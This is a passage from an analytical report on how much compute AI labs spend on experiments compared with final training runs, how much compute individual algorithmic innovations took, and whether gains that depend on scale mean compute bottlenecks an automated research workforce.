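The cost of the final runs is less certain, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's run by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and lasted 90 to 165 days, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three estimates were at the low end, and $1.2 billion,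 about a quarter of the development budget, if all three were at the high end. Even in the latter case, OpenAI spent most of the budget on something other than final runs.

### Two Chinese companies and two open projects

In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of each company's final training runs. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it.

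Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its training compute by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour of real use, then multiplying by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. A chip never reaches its advertised speed, so they assumed that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of it, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, achieves much less. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for these uncertain quantities to get a range for each company.

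The table sets their results beside OpenAI's and beside the two open projects whose logs gave the ratio directly, Olmo 3 and Moshi.

| Developer or project | Period | Development compute | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | whole project | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 18% |
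| Moshi | whole project | 3,534 training runs | under 4% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. The total may also be too low, because Epoch AI elsewhere gives almost the same amount, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that figure is right, a full year cost more and final runs took a smaller share. Z.ai's $216 million covers only compute that it rented for research. Z.ai also owns some hardware, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

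Olmo 3's final-run share of 18% leaves out the compute used for synthetic data, which the companies' totals include. Adding the 4.9 million chip-hours the project spent generating that data would lower the share to about 11%, if we ignore the difference between the two kinds of chip. None of these figures is precise, but the errors would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, for final runs to have taken most of the compute in any of these cases. Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, but found that three data points were too few to tell.

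### Why dollars are not FLOP

Most of these shares measure money, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy for months. During experiments, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle between runs, after crashes and while someone looks for a bug. If experiments performed half as many operations per hour of chip time as final runs, then final runs that took 10% of the money would perform about 18% of the operations.

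Some of this waste comes from a shortage of labour. A chip that sits idle overnight until a researcher fixes a bug would sit idle for only minutes if an AI system were working around the clock. If we assume half efficiency, though, even perfect attention would only double the number of experiments on the same chips, which is a useful but one-time gain.

### How many near-frontier experiments could OpenAI afford?

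The 2024 figures allow a rough count of the experiments that OpenAI could have run at 1% of GPT-4.5's scale. One such experiment would take 1.85 million chip-hours, which is about 6,300 H100s for 12 days, and would cost $3.9 million at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. If OpenAI had spent its whole non-final budget this way, it could have run

$4.5 billion / $3.9 million ≈ 1,150 experiments.

Changing only the guesses about GPT-4.5 could put this number anywhere between 380 and 3,500. If experiments are half as efficient as the final run, each needs twice the chip time, and the count falls to about 575. If synthetic data and unreleased models also took half the money, it falls to about 290.

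OpenAI's disclosures of its data centres' electrical power provide a separate check. From these, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the total grew steadily, the chips would have supplied about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. Development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending that year. If it took the same share of the chips, about 1.2 billion hours remained after the final runs, enough for about 620 experiments before the two corrections and 160 after them. The final runs would then have used about a sixth of development compute instead of a tenth. The two methods differ because OpenAI's reported spending works out at about $3.60 per H100-hour, more than Epoch AI assumed.

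OpenAI could probably have run 150 to 1,150 near-frontier experiments in 2024, or 3 to 22 a week. In practice it ran fewer, because it also needed compute for smaller trials and perhaps a few much larger ones. A test at 10% of GPT-4.5's scale uses as much compute as ten of these experiments.

At three experiments a week, a lab can test its most promising ideas at that size but has to choose them carefully. A thousand times as many researchers using the same chips would still share three experiments a week. Their extra ideas would help only if the researchers chose much better experiments or learned what they needed from smaller ones. At 0.01% of GPT-4.5's scale, the same budget would cover between 15,000 and 115,000 experiments. The extent to which compute limits a large automated workforce therefore depends mostly on how small its experiments can be and still be informative.

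### Spending through the third quarter of 2026

Budgets have grown much larger since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent $9.86 billion, according to figures from its stock-market filing in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Sacra's nine-month totals and the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) imply that Anthropic spent $2.05 billion in the same quarter of 2025, a 4.8-fold rise in a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

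These sums include the cost of serving customers, which has been growing faster than the cost of development at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the share used for development fell from about three quarters to about half, so development compute rose about 2.7-fold. Spending on development compute rose only about 1.6-fold, from $5 billion to about half of the $16 billion bill, partly because newer chips did more work per dollar.

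Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Most went to research and development, which therefore took at least $4.5 billion in six months, against a reported $4.1 billion in the whole of 2025. If final runs took no more than a quarter of the 2026 amount, as at the three companies above, Anthropic spent over $3 billion on the rest of its development work.

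Spending overstates the growth of compute in 2026 because prices went up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of the year, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter. The company says this compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. In earlier years, spending understated the growth of compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025.

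The leading labs could expand this fast because they started with a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half. World supply tripled that year. If Anthropic and OpenAI began with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while world supply kept tripling, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

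### What heavy spending can prove

AI companies could spend their experiment budgets on staff instead, so they must expect the experiments to be useful. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on development compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs apart from serving customers. Compute therefore made up 75% of the combined spending at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and at least 59% at Anthropic. These shares match the range that Ho and Whitfill use as the weight on compute in their estimates.

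Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts are stronger evidence, because they show what the company would pay for extra chips when prices were high. It may have wanted the chips for customers, but if most of its compute was still going to development, as in the first half of the year, it could have served those customers with chips its researchers were using. It evidently preferred to pay the higher price, even at an operating loss, though $2 billion of charges for a donation scheme also contributed to that loss. Moving work between different kinds of chip takes effort, and Anthropic may have been unable to do it quickly. Still, the contracts are hard to reconcile with the idea that additional compute was of little use to its research.

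The discussion so far concerns the value of small changes in compute, but sceptics and optimists about an intelligence explosion disagree about what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold and compute did not grow at all. The table compares three hypothetical labs that each spend two thirds of their research budget on compute and one third on researchers. They differ only in σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. The table uses the production function from the start of the report, with each lab's current pace set to 1.

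| σ | Pace with half the compute | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 1.50 | 0.64 | 64 |

The three labs have indistinguishable budgets, and losing half its compute would slow each of them by nearly the same amount, 36% to 38%. But with a thousand times the labour, one lab speeds up two and a half times and another 64 times. The billions spent on experiments are evidence that compute is valuable, but none of the figures in this section weakens the case for an explosion.

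We also can't tell from the budgets whether progress would stop without experiments, because no leading lab has tried to do without them. In the formula, progress falls to zero along with compute whenever σ is 1 or less, but nobody has observed this in a lab.

Companies also fund experiments based on their value to the business, which may differ from their contribution to algorithmic progress. Some experiments are "derisking runs", which check that a planned final run will not fail. They protect a large investment but may yield no new method. Others repeat work that a competitor has done in secret. A lab would gladly pay to learn such a result six months sooner, even though the field as a whole learns nothing. Total spending therefore probably overstates the compute used to develop new algorithms.

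Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to both sides. The company writes that its ability to develop models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By November it had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Yet Rijo also quotes a warning in the amended filing that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company evidently expects AI labour to speed up its research a great deal. But its compute is also growing several-fold a year, so even if the forecast comes true, we will not know what the same AI labour could have done with the previous year's compute.

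Changes in a lab's budget could be better evidence about σ than the budget's size, because they show how the lab responds to prices. Chips became more expensive in 2026, for example. If a GPU-hour costs 30% more and salaries stay the same, a cost-minimising lab with a σ of 0.71 will cut its compute per researcher by 17%, and one with a σ of 1.5 will cut it by 33%. But the leading labs were multiplying their compute that year, so neither cut would have been visible.

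## How much compute individual innovations took to develop

Company budgets show what labs spend on experiments overall, but not how much compute it takes to develop one useful idea. Published papers give some evidence on this, because researchers who introduce a method usually describe the models they trained to test it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations. He is not the Matthew Barnett who argued for a low σ with Ege Erdil.

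The reported experiments behind all 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could repeat them in about a million chip-hours, for $1.5 million to $3 million. That is tiny compared with the roughly $4.5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 on development compute other than final training runs. Either the published experiments are a small part of the work behind an innovation, or labs spend most of their experiment budgets on something other than inventing methods like these, and probably both are true.

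### How Barnett chose and counted the innovations

Barnett started with two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and three earlier models that they build on. The developers had described their training in unusual detail. Barnett listed the pretraining innovations used in these models, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them. The list includes changes to architecture, data and training methods, faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, and ways of splitting a training run across many chips. It also includes studies of scaling laws, which help developers decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more text.

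For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). One H100 provides about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
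| Transformer | 2017 | Processes all the words of a text in parallel | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips to save memory | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a core step of the Transformer by moving less data | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

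Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP. Nearly all of these do the same mathematics as before more efficiently. The finished model would be the same, so researchers can check such a method in a few training steps, though those steps may still require many chips. ZeRO used the equivalent of 50 H100s, and a test of a way to combine several kinds of parallel training used the equivalent of about 480. The other 27 innovations took between 2 × 10^18 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of about 200,000.

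Barnett reports that about half of the innovations could have been developed with less compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that about half could have been developed on eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Of the 36 innovations, 20 took less than that, and one more took almost exactly that amount.

The hardware result is weaker, because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure. Thirteen of those fit on eight H100s, and another is at the limit. Of the twelve innovations that took more than 10^22 FLOP, ten have no hardware figure and the other two needed more than eight H100s, so the share of all 36 that would fit on eight H100s is probably below half. The hardware and compute limits also exclude different innovations, and only 12 to 14 of the 36 would have met both.

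### The Transformer's development

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer as a design for machine translation. They trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model took 12 hours to train and a bigger one took 3.5 days. They also reported 18 variants of the base model, such as ones with more or fewer layers. If each variant took 12 hours, and the team trained both main models once for German and once for French, all the reported experiments would have taken about 17 days on that machine.

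Barnett's total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP could be off by a factor of three, depending on the method of counting. For the big model alone, Vaswani and colleagues got 2.3 × 10^19 by multiplying the training time by the estimated speed of the chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gets 7 × 10^18 by counting the operations that the design and data require. The higher figure assumes that the chips ran at about 90% of their top speed, whereas 30% to 50% is typical of large runs. Applied to all the reported experiments, the method behind the higher figure gives about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still only a tenth of what Vaswani and colleagues give for training the best earlier French translation system in their comparison.

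Many university groups could have afforded such a machine. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that a server with eight cheaper Nvidia chips cost about $20,000, well below a researcher's annual pay. Additional researchers with ordinary equipment might therefore have found the Transformer sooner, which is evidence against compute being a hard bottleneck at the time.

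However, the 17 days may leave out most of the search. According to a footnote in the Transformer paper, one author evaluated "countless model variants" and two others built new software that greatly sped up the research, so some of the team's labour went into making it possible to run more experiments on the same chips.

### Comparison with the largest training runs

Developing FlashAttention took very little compute by the standards of 2022. Google had announced PaLM, one of that year's largest language models, nearly two months before FlashAttention came out. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as all the reported FlashAttention experiments combined.

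Some innovations were developed with compute much closer to that of the largest models of their time. In 2019 Nvidia researchers developed tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips. Their experiments took 7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly two thirds of the compute for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system and the largest 2019 model in Epoch AI's table. But tensor parallelism also leaves the model's mathematics unchanged, so a few training steps would have been enough to check it. The researchers trained whole models to show what the method made possible. In cases like this, the compute a team used doesn't show how much it needed to develop the method.

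How far the Transformer's compute fell below the 2017 frontier depends on which estimate of the frontier we use. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, above 10^23 FLOP, at least 2,500 times the Transformer's reported total. Epoch AI's table now gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, 16 times the Transformer's total.

### Why compute per innovation has risen

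Barnett also found a trend that supports the sceptics. Among innovations that used significant FLOP, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. Barnett uses an estimate that computing performance per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the recent rate at 1.49-fold. Even at the higher rate, spending on compute per innovation grew about 1.7-fold a year.

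Researchers may now need larger experiments, perhaps because they have already found the easy improvements or because they must show that a method works on larger models. They may also use more compute simply because they have more chips. Barnett finds that teams with more hardware tend to use more FLOP, which suggests that the availability of hardware affects how much compute they use. But we would see the same pattern if labs gave the most chips to the projects that needed them.

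The choice of models probably exaggerates the trend. Developers can include a very recent idea only if they hear of it in time, so the newest innovations in a model are often their own. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek or Meta. The median for those eight is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20 times the median for the 2023 innovations with significant FLOP. The median probably rose because well-equipped companies were testing their own methods on large models, while ideas that took little compute and that universities published in 2024 came too late for Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed for research can hardly have grown that much in a year.

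Compute per innovation has still grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If every innovation required experiments using a fixed fraction of frontier training compute, compute per innovation should have grown about as fast. Even the top of Barnett's interval, 3.4-fold a year, is well below that rate. This weakens the sceptics' best argument for a low σ, that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

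The 2024 innovations fit this pattern less well. Their median is about 0.3% of the compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model, whereas the 2023 median was about 0.03% of the compute for GPT-4. The 2024 innovation that took the most compute, a method that trains a model to predict several words at once, used 1% of Llama 3.1's compute. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is also fast enough to limit how many innovations a lab can develop. OpenAI's development compute rose about 2.7-fold in 2025, so if each innovation required 2.5 times as much compute as the year before, the company could develop only slightly more of them.

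### What the published figures leave out

Papers seldom report failed experiments or early exploration, so Barnett's totals are too low. The gap can be large. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs for a language-analysis model that some of them had published in 2018, and found that developing it took 4,789 jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours over about six months. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours, about 0.05% of that total, and a full round of tuning takes about 1%.

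To test how much this matters, we can scale up the 27 significant totals. If the true amounts were ten times the reported ones, 15 of the 36 innovations would fit under GPT-2's compute instead of 20, so the finding that about half would fit is fairly robust to a tenfold error. If the true amounts were a hundred times the reported ones, 12 would fit, but only three of those are innovations that took more than negligible FLOP.

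Barnett's totals are also too low because the method misses most later tests of an innovation. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) describes a follow-up study that took about four years of GPU time, roughly ten times as much as the experiments reported in the original Transformer paper, though on different chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers may discover a scale-dependent innovation in small experiments but confirm its main benefits only in large ones. It classifies the Transformer as scale-dependent.

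According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers tested multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, mainly on small models in 2019, and its value became clear only as models grew. Barnett does count some later tests, listing DeepSeek's own trials of two existing training methods as separate innovations.

The figure for each innovation also excludes the earlier research it built on. For instance, grouped-query attention refines multi-query attention, but its total covers only the 2023 paper. Including earlier work would raise the figures, but many innovations build on the same work, so adding all of its compute to each of them would count the same experiments many times.

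The totals are probably also too low because closed labs run some of the largest experiments and publish few of them. Leaving out post-training may have the opposite effect. Barnett suggests that post-training innovations may have taken less compute to develop, because post-training itself used less. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77% with a small amount of extra training compute. But outsiders don't know how many experiments OpenAI ran to develop that training, and companies have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

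Finally, Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, which could bias the result in either direction. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarizes the paper that found progress came in bursts, attributes a combined 91% of the estimated efficiency gains at large scale to the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data. The Transformer's reported experiments took about a fiftieth of GPT-2's compute, while the Chinchilla experiments took 55 times GPT-2's compute. A limit at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer experiments but not the Chinchilla experiments as they were carried out. The share of progress the limit would have allowed therefore depends mostly on how the 91% divides between the two innovations.

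### What the evidence says about compute caps

Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping researchers' compute, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. Barnett drew the same conclusion about US export controls on chips.

The data do show that many methods in leading models came from projects whose published experiments were small. Researchers under a cap would also economise by training smaller models and stopping weak trials early, and they could run their chips for longer. In a week, eight H100s at 40% of top speed could perform as many operations as it took to train GPT-2, and in a year they could perform about 10^23. Of the 36 innovations, 29 each took less than that yearly total, although some of the models would not fit in the chips' memory and the results would arrive much later.

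But the data don't show that progress under a cap would have been nearly as fast. If all innovations mattered equally and researchers found no substitutes, losing half of them would halve the pace. Researchers might also have had no reason to develop some of the remaining half. ZeRO, for example, solves a problem that arises when a model is too large for the memory of its chips, and a strict cap would keep most people from training such models.

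A cap at GPT-2's level would also be much more restrictive today than in the past. All eight innovations from 2024 would have exceeded it, and none has a hardware figure to compare with the other limit. Barnett accepts that caps at the levels projected for 2028 may slow progress, and the institute describes the paper on its page as "some initial work".

Automation would add researchers without adding chips, whereas a cap cuts compute and leaves the number of researchers unchanged. The compute needed for each innovation would therefore determine how many projects the larger workforce could run. At the 2024 median of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, an innovation would cost about $130,000 to $250,000 in compute. OpenAI's $4.5 billion would have paid for 18,000 to 35,000 projects of that size, probably far more than its staff could have designed. If failures and later tests raise the cost a hundredfold, the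 same money would have paid for only 180 to 350 projects, and extra researchers would soon have been competing for chips.

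## Whether gains found in small experiments explain progress in large models

Many methods in today's leading models came out of small published experiments, but the size of those experiments doesn't show how much compute the methods require. An innovation can need compute at three stages. Researchers need some to discover the idea, usually more to confirm that it works in a large model, and perhaps far more in the final training run before the idea brings a benefit. Experiment compute covers the first two stages, while the benefit depends on the size of the final run. Most research on this question measures the benefit, but some people have read it as evidence about discovery.

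### Removing modern methods from a small model

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the innovations behind that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They built a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error, or loss. They chose a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

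| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.87 |
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
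| Recent learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains were smaller in combination. When the team reversed four components at once, to get close to the 2017 Transformer, the individual results implied a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency. The measured loss was only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. The old components probably suited one another, so each does more harm alone in a modern model than it does alongside the others. A researcher who tests ideas one at a time can therefore overestimate their combined benefit.

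The whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 6.28-fold gain at this scale. LSTMs, the leading design for language before the Transformer, read text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues also searched the literature for innovations they hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. They credit mixture-of-experts models with a gain of about twofold, and all the untested innovations together with less than tenfold. Their own experiments account for a factor of less than 10 out of 22,000, and including the gains estimated from the literature brings the total to less than 100.

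### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain comes from two scale-dependent innovations, and the Transformer is by far the larger of the two. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve of loss against compute for each. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. An LSTM needs 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

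Between those two points, compute rises 30-fold and the gain rises about fourfold, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be roughly 10,000, even if nobody had improved the Transformer in the meantime.

The Chinchilla rule, which divides training compute between a larger model and more text, accounts for most of the rest. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, so a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which switching to the Chinchilla rule gains almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 and about 7 at 10^23.

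Small experiments had led to the wrong recommendations for large models. Later researchers attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study and partly to errors in method, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful work could have corrected the errors in method without more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues take a training run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP as the frontier in 2025. At that scale, the combined gain over an LSTM is a factor of 21,400. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the Transformer accounts for about 68% of the gain and the Chinchilla rule for about 23%.

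Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which they describe as about a third of the gain they set out to explain. That share is too high, because the 22,000-fold gain they compare it with would take only 9.6 years at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Over the full eleven years, efficiency would rise about 93,000-fold at that rate, so the unexplained factor is closer to 13 than to 3.

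### When growth in compute looks like new ideas

Suppose a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its algorithms would appear to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer, and so no progress.

This weakens Davidson's argument that, because progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, they can't have been the bottleneck. Measured progress could have continued even if researchers were finding much less, as long as training runs kept growing.

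Steven Byrnes makes a similar criticism of the 2024 estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A reader replied that the data include models from different years with similar compute, so the statistics should in principle separate the two sources of progress, but accepted that the results are very noisy because compute and date are so closely correlated.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, existing models of an intelligence explosion attribute progress either to research effort alone or to research effort combined with experiment compute. None of them counts growth in training compute as a source of progress, so they may overstate how much additional research would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

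According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply only a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 for models trained with a fixed 10^18 FLOP, compared with a 21,400-fold gain at the frontier. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. But this figure probably underestimates what research on fixed compute could have achieved, because it includes only methods that labs kept while their compute was growing. Researchers who expected to stay at 10^18 FLOP would have looked for methods that help at that size, including some that large labs had no reason to keep.

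### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

Epoch AI notes that the experiments behind these numbers used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and that the LSTMs used less than 10^17. The conclusions concern models trained with 10^23 FLOP. Even the 26-fold gain depends on extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10^16, and no LSTM in the study used that much.

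Small errors in the fitted curves matter a lot over such a distance. In a later sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain up to 2023 at 3,360. When they made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain in nearly every case, so its size is much less certain than its source.

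The comparison also depends on how well each design is tuned. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on large batches of text, but with small batches it came within a factor of two of one trained with AdamW. Researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper.

Other work suggests that more gains depend on scale than Gundlach and colleagues found. They treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study with a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another with a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

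### The Chicago experiments

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, sorted innovations into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. "Compute-dependent" means much the same as "scale-dependent". The compute-dependent innovations include the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words.

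They then tested five methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run for the larger one.

| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
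| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, the pattern Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank as the model grew, and their combined gain halved. If that trend continued, these methods would be useless at the frontier, which is unlikely, since leading models use them. Results from two models so close in size can't establish a trend in either direction.

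The reported gain for sparse attention is also inconsistent with its loss. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, well below the baseline's 3.54. By the study's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss has a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, by a much smaller margin. If the losses are right, sparse attention was harmful in the smaller model but clearly helpful in the larger one, and the evidence for scale dependence is stronger than the table suggests.

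The study's largest estimates come from published results. It estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer, based on the 2017 translation tests. Training took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base Transformer and 2.3 × 10^19 for the bigger one, on a single machine with eight chips. The most important scale-dependent innovation was therefore already far ahead of its rivals in a small experiment. For mixture-of-experts, the top estimate of an 11-fold gain comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

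Henry Josephson, a co-author of the study, drew a stronger conclusion in a guest article for Epoch AI. Josephson wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and that compute-dependent innovations accounted for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. The paper's estimates put their share at 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale. According to the paper, researchers may discover such innovations in small experiments, and its evidence doesn't show that developing them requires large ones.

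Josephson also responded to Davidson's suggestion that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson argued that leading labs now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, and that experiments of this size are probably large enough to reveal promising compute-dependent ideas. If so, total experiment compute matters a great deal, but labs don't need to run near-frontier experiments constantly, and the sceptics lose their best reason for treating those experiments as the scarce input.

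### Discovering an idea and confirming it

Researchers can sometimes detect that a gain depends on scale without training large models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. They could see that the Transformer's loss falls faster with scale than the LSTM's, using about a millionth of the compute of the frontier runs they wanted to explain. But they already knew which two designs to compare, whereas a researcher in 2016 would have had to pick the Transformer out of many candidates and test each of them at several sizes.

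Labs with large computers need less skill to find ideas whose benefits depend on scale. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, whereas at small scale a good idea with poor settings can lose to a well-tuned old design. A lab without large computers would need better researchers, or more of them, to notice the same ideas, substituting labour for compute.

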